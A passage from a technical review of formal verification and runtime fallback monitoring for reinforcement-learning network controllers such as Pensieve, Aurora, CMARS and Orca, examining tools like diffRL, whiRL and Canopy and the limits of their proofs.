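RL-Cache also transforms its inputs before they reach the neural network, so an operator's condition on object size has to go through the same transformation. For instance, if the policy used the base-2 logarithm of the size in megabytes, a range of 1 to 8 MB would become 0 to 3. This works when the transformation turns a range into one or more ranges. The researchers tested the tool on generic properties, such as which on-off settings of the units are possible. An operator might ask whether RL-Cache will store a small, recently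 requested object in preference to a large, stale one, but the researchers report no proof of this or any other practical rule.

### Comparing two decisions of the same policy

A point property is a property stated around one fixed input state or reference action. The steady-session proof covers a region that spans 16.2% of the range of each of 25 inputs, or roughly 0.162²⁵ = 2 × 10⁻²⁰ of the joint input space. Point properties also require someone to choose each state and know the right action there, which is difficult for controllers trained by trial and error.

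Zangooei and colleagues avoid this with symbolic properties, which compare two decisions of the same policy over whole ranges of inputs. Their tool, diffRL, checks statements of the form

f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d for every x in X and every permitted s

where π is the policy, X is the set of input states under study, s is a small change to the inputs, f compares the two actions, and d is the tolerance. They use two kinds:

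- **Robustness:** every input may change by up to ε in either direction, and the action may change by at most d.
- **Monotonicity:** one input rises by up to ε while the others stay the same, and the action may move in the wrong direction by at most d.

If the action should rise with the input, f has to be π(x) − π(x + s), which is how far the action falls when the input rises from x to x + s. The general definition in the diffRL paper reverses this difference, which would limit rises instead of falls. The action pairs listed for the experiments are in the right order, so the mistake seems confined to the formula.

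To check a property, diffRL gives the solver two copies of the policy with identical weights, one receiving x and the other x + s. Existing solvers handle this badly because neither action is known in advance, so diffRL makes a separate query for each pair of actions that would break the property. Each query checks whether any permitted x and s make the first copy choose action i and the second choose action j. The property fails exactly when at least one of these pairs is possible, so dividing the problem this way involves no approximation.

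One property to prove is that Pensieve does not respond to higher throughput with a much lower bit rate. This takes six queries, one for each forbidden pair of bit rates: 4300 kbps followed by 1200, 750 or 300; 2850 followed by 750 or 300; and 1850 followed by 300. Robustness takes twelve, because rises count as well. Zangooei and colleagues describe a violation as a fall of more than three levels, but the six pairs include falls of exactly three.

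This tolerance is generous enough to pass a policy that drops from 4300 to 1850 kbps when throughput rises slightly. Permitted drops can also add up, so with ε = 0.01, a total rise of 0.03 could take the choice from 4300 to 1850, then to 750 and then to 300 kbps without breaking the property at any step. Only a tolerance of zero would prevent this, because if the bitrate never drops over any small rise in throughput, it cannot drop over a large one.

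### Three solvers and a time limit

Zangooei and colleagues sent their queries to three solvers, allowing 600 seconds for each. Gurobi uses the mixed-integer encoding. Marabou works through the on and off cases of the ReLU units and can split a query into parts that run in parallel. Alpha-Beta-CROWN calculates limits on every unit's output, layer by layer, and splits the input ranges when those limits are too loose to settle the query.

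The toy policy g shows how splitting the input range helps. Suppose we want to know whether g ever exceeds 0.75 when x is between 0.8 and 1.0. The first unit outputs 0.6 to 0.8 and the second 0 to 0.2. Treating them as independent puts g between 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, which is too wide to rule out values above 0.75. Splitting the range at 0.9 gives limits of 0.3 to 0.7 for the lower half and 0.1 to 0.5 for the upper half, so g never exceeds 0.75. Its true range is 0.2 to 0.6.

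Each query ends as safe, unsafe or unknown. Safe means that no permitted input produces the forbidden pair, and an unsafe result comes with a counterexample. Unknown means that time ran out, and an operator should not count it as safe or unsafe. A property with five safe queries and one unknown query remains unproved.

### What diffRL found in Pensieve and CMARS

In these tests, Zangooei and colleagues examined two new Pensieve policies at several points during training, one with 103,174 parameters and the other with 27,142. The two earned almost the same reward, but the smaller one left about 45% fewer queries unresolved. An operator who wants proofs therefore has a good reason to prefer a small policy when it performs as well. Some of the extra answers may be violations, so the smaller policy isn't necessarily safer.

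Using several solvers also helped. Marabou could not process Pensieve because the policy handles groups of inputs separately. In about 60% of the resolved queries for the larger policy, one of the other two solvers settled the query while the other ran out of time. For the smaller policy, this share was about 35%.

Most queries had an answer when per-feature coverage, the percentage of each input's range included in the analysis, was between 60% and 80%. The number of unknowns grew as coverage approached 100%. At 60%, the analysis leaves out the lowest and highest fifths of each range. For g, it covers only 0.2 to 0.8, where the policy never falls, so a proof at 60% would succeed but miss the drop above 0.8.

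Which part of the input range the analysis omits can matter more than how much it omits. One of the Pensieve properties, "rebuffering avoidance", requires the policy not to pick a much higher bit rate when the buffer holds less video. Most queries for this property were safe at 60% and 80% coverage. If the buffer's range is 0 to 60 seconds, 60% coverage runs from 12 to 48 seconds and excludes the nearly empty buffers that the property is meant to address.

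Zangooei and colleagues describe the last six inputs as showing which bit rates are available, and assume that every bit rate is available. In the original Pensieve, these inputs are the sizes of the next chunk, so the proofs may not cover videos whose chunk sizes vary.

The most striking counterexample came from a version of CMARS that can assign a group of users any of 30 levels of radio capacity. With few active devices and no recent breach of the service agreement, it assigned 3 units. Changing its inputs by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the assignment to 29. Measurement error could easily change the inputs by that much.

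An operator can check this case by running the policy twice, but its importance is harder to judge. In a quiet network the other groups may not need the capacity, so the immediate harm could be small, though CMARS is supposed to use as little capacity as possible. Zangooei and colleagues consider such cases operationally meaningful and underrepresented in the training data, but do not report how often these cases occur.

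A second CMARS policy, with 15 levels, switched from 9 units to 1 after a small change. The queues were about half full, many devices were active and there had been recent breaches, so losing eight units could hurt users directly. Adding a layer did not reliably reduce violations. Among the 15-level policies, the three-layer policy had considerably more violations than the two-layer one.

A counterexample is only one point, and an operator would also want to know how large the faulty region around it is. Some methods map the whole region, but exact ones are slow. On VCAS, a benchmark based on aircraft collision avoidance, Marzari and colleagues report that an exact map took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method covered 90.8% of the region in 12.8 seconds.

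### Aurora and the meaning of 70% coverage

Aurora outputs a number instead of choosing from a list, so its properties don't have to be split into pairs of actions. The original policy uses an activation function that many solvers cannot handle, so Zangooei and colleagues analysed a version retrained with ReLU units. They say this version performs comparably, but their proofs do not apply to the original policy.

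They tested three properties. The first two were that neither a higher share of acknowledged packets nor a lower latency ratio should turn a rate increase into a decrease. The third was that small changes to all nine inputs should not turn an increase into a decrease, or a decrease into an increase. All three solvers proved all three properties over 70% of each input's range. Over the full range, Gurobi found a counterexample to each property, and the other two solvers ran out of time.

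A coverage of 70% restricts each input to 70% of its range, so for nine inputs it leaves 0.7⁹ = 0.040, or about 4%, of the joint input space.

| Coverage of each input | Joint coverage with 9 inputs | Joint coverage with 25 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.0% | 0.0003% |
| 70% | 4.0% | 0.013% |
| 80% | 13.4% | 0.38% |
| 90% | 38.7% | 7.2% |

The proof could cover a much higher or lower share of decisions in service than of the joint space. Many combinations in the remaining 96% may never occur. But an uncongested path without losses has a latency ratio close to 1, its minimum, and an acknowledgment ratio close to 1, normally its maximum. If the analysed ranges end at these values, 70% coverage leaves out some of the most ordinary states. An operator can measure the share in service by logging the controller's inputs and counting how many recorded states are inside the region the proof covers.

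The failures at 100% are judged on the mean output of Aurora's neural network, but the controller draws its action from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation σ = 0.5. A violation requires the mean to be at least μ = 0.25 for one input and at most −0.25 for the other. Zangooei and colleagues put the resulting chance of drawing a positive action and then a negative one at about 40%, but the formula in their appendix gives about 48%. The formula is Φ(μ/σ)², where Φ(v) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below v, and with μ/σ = 0.5 it equals 0.691² = 0.478.

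That figure assumes independent draws and means of exactly 0.25 and −0.25. Means farther from zero make a reversal more likely, and a 40% chance would correspond to a μ of about 0.34σ. For comparison, two draws with a mean of zero have a 25% chance of coming out positive and then negative, even if the inputs do not change.

A reversal of this kind can be tiny. With Aurora's damping constant of 0.025, an action of 0.25 raises the sending rate by about 0.6%, and −0.25 lowers it by about the same amount. The study doesn't report how large the reversals in the three counterexamples were, so they could be harmless or serious. Some large reversals also don't count as violations, such as a mean that falls from 0.24 to −5, because the first value is below the threshold.

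### Counterexamples that no network could produce

diffRL lets each input vary over its range, and many of the resulting combinations are impossible. Zangooei and colleagues reply that this does not undermine a proof of safety. If the policy behaves acceptably in every combination, it also behaves acceptably in the smaller set that can really occur, whatever sequence of events led there. The argument is correct, and it is a considerable strength of the method, because the analyst needs no model of the network. It applies only within the stated ranges, however, and only to the property that the solver checked.

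A counterexample, however, may be a combination that no network can produce, in which case we learn nothing from it about the controller in service. Marzari and colleagues describe the same problem for policies with an internal memory, where the solver may use a memory state that no real history could have produced. Including impossible states also makes the queries harder to solve, so some of the unknown results may come from states that cannot occur.

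Zangooei and colleagues suggest adding constraints to rule out such counterexamples. Suppose a controller should lower its rate when the latest bandwidth measurement falls, but an analyst accepts that it might not if all earlier measurements were rising. The analyst can exclude rising histories, because a comparison between two measurements is a linear constraint. The relation between Pensieve's inputs is harder to express as a constraint, because a chunk's size equals throughput multiplied by download time, and a product of two variables is not linear. The analyst would have to approximate the product, or check afterwards whether a counterexample implies a possible chunk size.

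### Where properties come from, and what passing them is worth

Networking experts supplied every property in these studies, and they can overlook faults they haven't imagined or specify the wrong behavior. Zangooei and colleagues propose finding candidate properties automatically, by looking for inputs that consistently push the action in one direction on recorded traces. For example, on data below 0.8, the output of the toy policy g never falls as x rises. The method would therefore propose that it never falls anywhere, and the solver would then find the drop. But the method would not propose a property that exposes a fault already present throughout the recorded data.

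A policy that always gives the same output passes every robustness and monotonicity check, so Zangooei and colleagues recommend these checks for policies that already earn high rewards in training. Even then, a high reward shows good performance only in the training conditions, and the proof covers other input states without showing that the policy performs well in them.

Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) combine the two aims during training in *C3*, an early version of the work on Canopy. They argue that a yes-or-no verdict is little help in repairing a policy, because it doesn't show whether a change has brought the policy closer to passing. C3 calculates limits on the policy's output over a range of inputs and measures how far they extend beyond the permitted outputs. Suppose the action must not exceed zero when queueing delay is high. If the calculated upper limit falls from 0.3 to 0.1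 while the lower limit stays at −0.4, the policy still fails, but training can reward the improvement.

C3 adds this measure to the ordinary reward, which makes training less likely to produce a policy that passes by doing nothing useful. Its 95th-percentile queueing delay was up to 78% better than Orca's, with comparable link use. Its proofs cover large parts, but not all, of the input space.

A proof applies to one set of weights, so it does not carry over to a controller that has been trained further. Zangooei and colleagues saw some Pensieve queries change from safe to unsafe as training continued. The 2021 result about 1200 kbps likewise does not apply to their policies, despite the shared name and similar design. An operator who retrains a controller has to run the queries again and should allow time for this. Six queries at up to 600 seconds each take at most an hour on one solver,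 but the 210 robustness queries for the 30-level CMARS could take up to 35 hours.

Some limits on single decisions can be proved without a solver. In Orca, a conventional algorithm called Cubic chooses how much data to keep in transit. The learned part then outputs a number a between −1 and 1, and Orca multiplies Cubic's choice by 2²ᵃ. Whatever the weights, the result is between a quarter of Cubic's choice and four times it. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, Cubic called for more than 100 packets in transit on a link with short queues. Orca always stayed within its limit but repeatedly cut this to fewer than 50, leaving much of the link unused for a prolonged period.

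## Proving behaviour over many decisions

Orca's learned part can respect its limit at every decision and still leave a link mostly unused, because repeated cuts in the amount of data in transit add up. To rule this out, an analyst has to reason about sequences of decisions rather than single ones, which requires a description of how the network responds to each action.

### What a multi-step proof needs

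Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, apply a technique called model checking to network controllers. The analyst supplies four things besides the policy:

- the set of input states, usually a lower and an upper limit for each input
- a condition I(x) that picks out the states in which a run may begin
- a transition relation T(x, x′), which is true if the controller's action in state x could lead to state x′
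- a property that marks some states as bad or as good

The transition relation models the network. Much of it simply carries recent history from one state to the next, because controllers take that history as input. In the version of Aurora that Eliyahu and colleagues studied, an input state holds three statistics for each of ten intervals. Nine of the ten intervals in x′ must therefore match those in x, shifted by one place, and only the three statistics for the latest interval are new.

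A safety property requires that something never happens, for example that Aurora never holds its rate steady while half its packets are being lost. A single path to a bad state refutes it. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, for example that Aurora eventually speeds up on an idle link. No finite recording can refute a liveness property, because even after a thousand rate cuts, Aurora might still speed up at the next decision.

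The solver receives one copy of the policy for each step, and T links each copy's action to the next copy's inputs. The number of cases the solver may have to check grows exponentially with the number of steps. A policy with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations, and k copies have up to 2ᵏⁿ. For Aurora's 48 units, going from one step to five raises the maximum from 2⁴⁸ to 2²⁴⁰.

### Bounded model checking and induction on an idle link

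Bounded model checking looks for violations that fit into k states. For a safety property, where B(x) marks a bad state, the solver looks for states that satisfy

I(x₁) and T(x₁, x₂) and … and T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) and (B(x₁) or … or B(xₖ))

For a liveness property, it looks for a path on which no state is good and the last state equals an earlier one. The controller could then repeat that loop forever.

Take a made-up controller that sees only the latency ratios of the last two intervals, L₁ and then L₂, and chooses the action

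a = 1 − 200 × (L₂ − L₁)

A positive action raises the sending rate, as in Aurora. Suppose the ratio on an idle link always stays between 1.00 and 1.01. The controller raises its rate unless the ratio has just risen by 0.005 or more. The property to prove is that the controller eventually raises its rate on an idle link.

Bounded model checking finds no loop, because in any loop the ratio has to come back down, and the controller then raises its rate. But the solver checks only one value of k at a time, so a result for k = 10 doesn't rule out a loop for k = 11. It would also miss an endless run of rate cuts in which no state repeats exactly.

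A method called k-induction drops the conditions about where a run begins and whether it loops, and checks whether any k consecutive states can all fail to be good. If none can, every run of at least k states includes a good one.

| k | Latency ratios that prevent a rise k times in a row | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000, 1.006 | yes |
| 2 | 1.000, 1.005, 1.010 | yes |
| 3 | 1.000, 1.005, 1.010, then at least 1.015 | no |

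The controller cannot go three decisions in a row without raising its rate. This limit holds however long the connection lasts, so an endless run of failures to raise the rate is impossible.

If the formula is instead a = −0.2 − 200 × (L₂ − L₁), a steady ratio of 1.000 gives an action of −0.2, and the next state is identical to the last. Bounded model checking finds this loop at k = 2. With Aurora's damping constant, the rate keeps falling by 0.5% per interval, halving about every 139 intervals.

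To prove a safety property by induction, the analyst first uses bounded model checking to show that no run reaches a bad state within its first k states, then uses the solver to show that a bad state cannot follow k consecutive acceptable states. If the solver instead finds a sequence of k acceptable states followed by a bad one, the property may still hold, because the sequence may start in a state that no run reaches. The analyst then has to try a larger k.

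### Three tools and what they found

Kazak, Barrett and colleagues built Verily (*Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, 2019), which they believe was the first tool of this kind for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. They ran it only at k = 2. Verily passes its queries to Marabou, one of the solvers that diffRL later used.

Their most instructive test asked whether Custard, an earlier congestion controller by Jay and colleagues, could get stuck far below capacity when it was the only sender on a link. They modelled the network using only the observation that a lone sender holding a constant rate below capacity keeps getting the same measurements. In a stuck state, all past measurements are therefore the same, no packets are lost, and the policy keeps the rate unchanged. The solver took about a minute to show that no such state exists for any latency up to 100 milliseconds. This rules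 out Custard staying at one low rate, but not alternating between two, which would need a longer loop.

Eliyahu and colleagues used their tool, whiRL, to check sequences of up to k = 10 steps. Pensieve's inputs include the number of video chunks left, which falls at every step, so its states can't repeat and form a loop. For Pensieve they therefore checked "bounded liveness", which covers only whether the system can go a set number of steps without reaching a good state.

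Neither tool could prove a liveness property for runs of unlimited length. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) added k-induction in whiRL 2.0, described in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*. whiRL 2.0 alternates between the two methods, increasing k until it finds a violation, completes a proof or runs out of time.

The table gives the main results for three controllers. DeepRM, the only new one, assigns processors and memory in a computing cluster to waiting jobs. "Open" means the tool found no violation up to the stated k but did not prove that none exists.

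| Controller | Property | Tool | Result | k | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Excellent conditions: does not hold its rate forever | whiRL | Open | up to 10 | seconds |
| Aurora | Excellent conditions: eventually raises its rate | whiRL | Refuted | 2 | seconds |
| Aurora | Excellent conditions: eventually raises its rate | whiRL 2.0 | Proved | 2 | seconds |
| Aurora | Heavy loss: lowers its rate at once | whiRL | Refuted | 1 | seconds |
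| Aurora | Heavy loss: eventually lowers its rate | whiRL | Open | up to 8 | up to hours |
| Aurora | Heavy loss: eventually lowers its rate | whiRL 2.0 | Proved | 5 | about 4.5 hours |
| Pensieve | Last chunk, good conditions: picks the highest bit rate | Verily | Refuted | 2 | 100 minutes |
| Pensieve | Poor conditions: picks the lowest bit rate | Verily | Refuted | 2 | 100 minutes |
| Pensieve | Fast downloads: eventually leaves the lowest bit rate | whiRL | Refuted | 2 to 8 | seconds to an hour |
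| Pensieve | Slow downloads: eventually picks the lowest bit rate | whiRL | Open | 2 to 8 | seconds to an hour |
| Pensieve | Slow downloads: never picks the highest bit rate | whiRL 2.0 | Proved, for steady download times | 1 | about 20 minutes |
| DeepRM | Half the cluster free, five small jobs: starts one | Verily | Refuted | 2 | seconds |
| DeepRM | Cluster free, one large job: starts it | Verily | Proved | 2 | seconds |
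| DeepRM | Cluster full, five equal jobs: waits | Verily, whiRL | Refuted | 2, 1 | seconds |
| DeepRM | Any load, five equal jobs: prefers job 2 to waiting | whiRL 2.0 | Proved | 1 | seconds |

Although these methods can verify sequences of decisions, several of the results, including all the DeepRM properties and whiRL 2.0's proof about Pensieve, concern only one decision. Most of the evidence about long runs comes from Aurora, the smallest congestion-control policy in these studies.

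For Aurora under heavy loss, whiRL took seconds to check sequences of up to k = 3 decisions, minutes for up to 6, and hours for 7 and 8. At 9, it exceeded its 24-hour limit. Induction succeeded at k = 5, so Aurora lowers its rate at least once in any five decisions under those conditions. Without induction, more running time could not have proved this for connections of unlimited length.

Eliyahu and colleagues also checked Aurora during training. The two properties without a known violation already held after the first of seven training episodes, and the other two failed throughout. The researchers suspect that the reward penalizes some situations so heavily that the policy quickly learns to avoid them, but that it may never learn to avoid others. If so, longer training would not fix such failures, and the developers would have to change the reward or add a rule that overrides the policy.

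### Results that disagree

The two Aurora results on excellent conditions contradict each other if they concern the same policy and the same ranges. whiRL reported a loop in which Aurora keeps lowering its rate until it reaches the minimum and stays there. This loop would also satisfy whiRL 2.0's induction query, which has fewer conditions, but whiRL 2.0 found that nothing satisfies that query at the same k. Amir and colleagues write that they proved the property as whiRL had formulated it, but they do not explain why the results differ.

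The simplest explanation is that the teams trained separate copies of Aurora. Like Zangooei and colleagues, Eliyahu and colleagues had to retrain the policy with ReLU units, and another training run could have produced a policy without the loop. Running whiRL's counterexample through whiRL 2.0's policy would test this quickly.

The results for DeepRM are also muddled. Eliyahu and colleagues report verifying the property about five small jobs, but then describe the result about a single large job. Verily had proved the large-job property and refuted the small-job one. The whiRL 2.0 proof implies that DeepRM never waits when five small jobs are queued, which conflicts with Verily's counterexample unless the two tools examined different policies or restricted the inputs differently.

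DeepRM's input, a picture of the cluster, may be part of the problem. Many different pictures show the same load, and Kazak and colleagues found that details meant only for human viewers could change the decision. Most of those pictures probably never appeared in training.

The proof in whiRL 2.0 is more informative than the earlier counterexamples because it shows that DeepRM gives starting job 2 a higher score than waiting at every level of load. Trying to start a job on a full cluster is therefore its normal behaviour, not a rare error. This fault may do little harm if the cluster ignores requests it cannot meet.

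### How much an "eventually" guarantees

The proof at k = 2 shows that, on an idle link, Aurora never goes two decisions in a row without raising its rate. A controller could satisfy this property and still lower its rate indefinitely, for example by alternating actions of 0.1 and −2. Each pair of decisions would raise the rate by 0.25% and then lower it by about 4.8%, halving it about every 30 decisions.

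A better property would take little extra work to check. Over two decisions, Aurora's rate goes up exactly when the sum of the two actions is positive. This constraint is linear, so the same solver could check it.

Amir and colleagues do calculate how large a wrong decision can be. They use the solver to check whether Aurora's action can fall below a given negative value under excellent conditions, then adjust that value by binary search until they have the worst case to a chosen precision. Narrowing a range of width 2 to within 0.01 takes eight queries. They use the same search to find how heavy the loss must be before Aurora always slows down.

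For the second search, Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until all earned a similar reward. Some copies failed to slow down, but only when the highest recent ratio of packets sent to packets received was at least twice the lowest. Others failed once the ratio passed a fixed level, however much it varied. The training reward did not reveal this difference, so an operator cannot assume that two controllers with equal rewards will react alike to heavy loss.

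### What the network models leave out

In Aurora's model, T allows almost any new measurement to follow any sending rate, so the proofs do not depend on the link's capacity, other senders or a simulator. The properties, however, limit what the proofs cover. "Excellent conditions" means that all ten intervals have a latency ratio between 1.00 and 1.01, a latency gradient within 0.01 of zero, and no loss. Eliyahu and colleagues call such constants "fairly ad hoc".

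These ranges are narrow. The millisecond of noise that Jay and colleagues saw with real packets would push the ratio above 1.01 on every path with a minimum delay below 100 milliseconds, which includes many ordinary connections. A single reading outside the range also suspends the guarantee for ten decisions, because the reading stays in the history that long.

"Heavy loss" is similarly extreme. It requires at least two packets sent for every one received, with latency still close to its minimum. Neither proof covers a link that loses 10% of packets, where the ratio of packets sent to packets received is about 1.11.

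Pensieve's models, by contrast, are restrictive, because the solver cannot handle the product that links a chunk's size to its throughput and download time. Kazak and colleagues therefore ran 160 queries per property, each with one fixed history of download times and a realistic range of throughputs. They found many violations, including 55 cases where Pensieve picked the lowest bit rate when it should have picked the highest. But checking only 160 histories could not have proved that a property holds.

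whiRL 2.0's proof about Pensieve assumes four seconds of video in the buffer, a previous bit rate of 750 kbps, and the same download time for all eight recent chunks. That time runs from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1, which makes 111 cases. If the earlier chunks also had a bit rate of 750 kbps, the throughput is between 0.2 and 0.75 Mbps. A phone on a bus, whose chunks take 5 seconds, then 12, then 7, is outside the proof.

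The formula in Amir and colleagues' appendix also has a weaker conclusion than their description of the property, which says Pensieve must lower the resolution in poor conditions. The formula only requires that 4300 kbps is not the most probable choice, so a policy that always picked 2850 kbps would pass. At 0.2 Mbps, a chunk at that bitrate takes 57 seconds to download, so with four seconds in the buffer, playback would stall for 53 seconds.

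The property that whiRL refuted for Pensieve has the opposite weakness, since a sensible controller could violate it. It counts conditions as good if each chunk arrives in less than the four seconds it takes to play. At the lowest bit rate, a throughput just over 300 kbps is enough to meet this condition, but it is too low to sustain a bit rate of 750 kbps. Eliyahu and colleagues say the inputs in their counterexamples called for a higher resolution, but they do not give the throughputs. Their description of the transition relation also does not tie the buffer level to the download times, so a counterexample may contain a buffer level that could not have arisen.

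All three tools treat the policy as deterministic. A player that chooses its bit rate at random could violate a proved property at any step, and Eliyahu and colleagues leave such policies to future work. They also note that their models omit the hand-written checks that override the policy in some of these systems. These checks may therefore stop a violation before it reaches the network.

### Canopy and graded certificates

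Canopy is a version of Orca whose developers used proof during training. Instead of a solver, it uses abstract interpretation, which runs a whole range of input states through the policy at once. The developers first posted the work in 2024 as C3 and published it in 2026 at EuroSys, a computer systems conference.

C3 represents the range as a box, with a centre c and a half-width e for each input. A layer with weights M turns these into a new centre M·c and a new half-width |M|·e, where |M| contains the absolute values of the weights. Suppose a unit subtracts the latest queueing delay from the previous one, and both are between 0.4 and 0.6. The new centre is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the new half-width is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the output lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

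The method never misses a violation, but the range can be too wide, as it was for the toy policy g. If the link is steady and the two delays are always equal, g's true output is always 0.

Finally, C3 converts the range of actions into a range for the amount of data in transit. If the action lies between −0.4 and 0.1 and Cubic's output is 100 packets, Orca's formula gives 57 to 115 packets. If the property allows at most 100, the top of this range exceeds the limit by 15. Yang and colleagues give a higher score to a policy that exceeds the limit by 5 packets than to one that exceeds it by 15, and this score counts towards the training reward.

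Training targeted two properties. The performance property requires the amount of data in transit to grow when queueing delay is low and shrink when it is high. The robustness property requires that small measurement errors do not change the decision much. Only the inputs named in a property become ranges, and the others keep their concrete values. A certificate about delay therefore covers all delays in the range, but only for one combination of throughput, loss and the remaining measurements.

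Yang and colleagues define a property as a condition on a history of states and the single action that follows. Like the proofs in diffRL, each certificate therefore bounds one decision and does not establish what happens over a session. Training pushes the controller to satisfy the property at every step, which should make long runs of bad decisions less likely but does not rule them out.

C3 beat both Orca and conventional algorithms on some traces. At best, across a set of synthetic and recorded traces, its 95th-percentile queueing delay was 84% lower than Cubic's, and its average link use was 7% higher than that of Vegas. Yang and colleagues report no loss of link use compared with Orca, but there may be some, since Canopy's link use on random traces was about six percentage points below Orca's in later tests by Chen and colleagues.

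The case for robustness training rests partly on one trace, in which Yang and colleagues added random errors of up to 5% to the delay that Orca measured. Orca then kept very little data in transit even when delay was low, and left much of the link unused, though it had used the link well without the errors. In Chen and colleagues' tests, errors of the same size in the minimum round-trip time barely affected Orca. Its sensitivity may therefore depend heavily on which input contains the errors and on the trace. Yang and colleagues had built their traces by hand to look for failures.

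*Canopy* uses graded certificates to evaluate controllers as well as to train them, so an operator can compare two controllers that both fail a yes-or-no check. However, a poor score can come from a loose box as well as from a faulty policy. Splitting the input range into smaller boxes and scoring again would help to distinguish the two causes.

### Whether the method can cover a real network

Verification researchers argue, with good reason, that network controllers suit their methods. The policies are small. Eliyahu and colleagues list 48 units for Aurora, 20 for DeepRM and 384 for Pensieve, whereas image classifiers can have millions of parameters. The policies also take few inputs, and these have clear meanings, so analysts can write useful properties about them. Finally, consecutive states share part of their history, which rules out many sequences that the search would otherwise have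 to cover.

Even when the policy is small, the system to be verified can be large. Checking Aurora's 48 units over five steps already took hours, and whiRL's eight steps for Pensieve cover about a sixth of a 48-chunk video. A real transport stack also contains retransmission timers, delayed acknowledgments and other senders. None of the models above represents these in detail, and some of the worst failures that CC-Fuzz and AdvNet found arose from such mechanisms. ReGuard avoids the modelling problem by running Sage's actual code on emulated links, so it can find failures but cannot prove that there are none.

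A simple model can still support a valid proof if T allows every transition that the real network can produce, even if it also allows some that the network cannot. A property that holds in such a model also holds on the network, but a counterexample may be spurious because it may rely on transitions that the network cannot produce. Aurora's model is of this kind. Its proofs need no description of retransmission timers because the timers affect the policy only through the three statistics.

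If the model leaves out something that the network can do, a proof about the model does not cover those cases. The result for Custard assumes that a constant sending rate yields constant measurements. When a second sender starts using the link, the measurements change while Custard's rate does not, so the proof no longer applies, although the controller may still behave well.

Permissive models are limited because their excess can grow at every step. Suppose a queue starts within 10 packets of its target and the controller removes half of the remaining difference at each step. After ten steps, the true difference is at most 0.01 packets. A calculation with boxes treats the difference and the correction as unrelated, so each step multiplies the computed range by 1.5 instead of halving it. After ten steps, that range is plus or minus 577 packets, too wide to prove anything useful about the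 queue.

In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues describe the same trade-off across the field. Methods that follow ranges of states through a feedback loop become more conservative as the horizon lengthens, and splitting the ranges to regain precision soon becomes too slow. Only three of the methods they compare verify behaviour over several steps. Marzari and colleagues call scalability the main bottleneck. They also found no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification, so nobody can say which tool works best on network controllers.

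Two approaches can reduce the computation needed to verify behaviour over many decisions. The first, from control theory, uses functions that roughly measure how far the system is from danger. If the controller never lets this measure fall below zero, the system stays safe indefinitely, so the analyst has to check only one step at a time. Finding such a function requires either a good model of the system's dynamics or training another neural network, which itself needs verification. The second approach is probabilistic. It samples runs or propagates probabilities from step to step, and it bounds the chance of a violation instead of ruling one out.

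The survey lists mismatch between the model and the real environment as an open problem. An operator can detect some of this mismatch by using software to check whether T permits each pair of consecutive input states in a live network's logs. A single forbidden pair shows that the model does not cover the network. Finding none is weaker evidence that it does, because the logs include only transitions that have already happened.

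## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and switching to a fallback

Checking logs reveals a mismatch only after it has happened. A similar check can run while the controller is in service and switch to a fallback, a conventional hand-written algorithm, when conditions look unfamiliar. The operator then needs to know how reliably the check detects unfamiliar conditions and how well the fallback performs in them, rather than what the learned controller would do in every untested condition.

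Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, attribute the idea to Simplex, a design for safety-critical systems in which a simple controller takes over from an advanced one when a monitor detects unsafe behaviour. A later version for neural networks falls back on a verified controller, which network operators rarely have. Conventional algorithms have long track records, but AdvNet found at least one trace on which each of its 17 targets did badly.

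### Three signals that conditions are unfamiliar

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar tested this approach on Pensieve in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), using as the fallback a rule that picks the bit rate from the amount of video in the buffer. They compared three signals for deciding when to switch.

Input novelty measures how far current conditions are from the training data. A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around most of the training data and classifies anything outside it as unfamiliar. After each chunk, it receives the mean and standard deviation of the last ten throughputs, and the same two figures for earlier chunks. The fallback takes over after three "unfamiliar" results in a row.

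Policy disagreement compares five copies of Pensieve that differ only in their random starting weights. If copy i gives bit rate a the probability pᵢ(a), and p̄(a) is the average over the copies, the disagreement is

D = Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) ln(pᵢ(a) / p̄(a))

Identical copies score zero. Two copies that split their probability 90–10 and 10–90 between two bit rates score 0.74.

Value disagreement uses a single Pensieve policy and five neural networks that estimate its total future reward. Rotman and colleagues drop the two most extreme estimates, then add up the distances of the remaining three from their average. Remaining estimates of 40, 41 and 42 give a signal of 2, while 10, 40 and 70 give 60. They also drop the two most extreme of the five outputs when computing the other kind of disagreement.

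The fallback takes over when the variance of the disagreement between value estimates over the last five chunks repeatedly exceeds a threshold. Taken literally, this rule would never trigger the fallback if the estimates disagreed by 60 on every chunk, because the variance would be zero.

### Which signals worked for Pensieve

Rotman and colleagues used six sets of network traces. Two were recorded on mobile networks in Norway and Belgium, and four were artificial, with randomly drawn throughputs. They trained Pensieve on each set and tested it on the other five, giving 30 pairs of different training and test sets. Without a fallback, Pensieve usually did worse than the buffer-based rule in these tests, and sometimes worse than choosing bit rates at random.

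| Signal | Training time | Time per decision | Performance over the 30 shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input novelty | under 8 seconds | 0.5 ms | highest average and best worst case |
| Policy disagreement | about 8 hours per policy | 3 ms | average below random choice |
| Value disagreement | about 4 hours per network | 4 ms | highest single result |

All three signals improved on unprotected Pensieve in the average, the median and the worst case. Policy disagreement had a marginally better median than the other two, so its poor average must come from very bad results on some shifts, which an operator who looked only at the median would have missed.

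Rotman and colleagues suggest that training can produce several good but different policies. Copies of the controller then disagree even in familiar conditions, so the disagreement threshold has to be high to avoid constant switching to the fallback. A high threshold makes the signal less sensitive when conditions change. The value networks do not have this problem because they all assess the same policy.

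Protection reduced Pensieve's performance in familiar conditions. The researchers set the thresholds so that all three signals gave the same QoE on the training distribution. When training and test traces came from the same set, protected Pensieve scored below unprotected Pensieve but above the buffer-based rule in all six cases. The researchers charted the loss but did not state its size.

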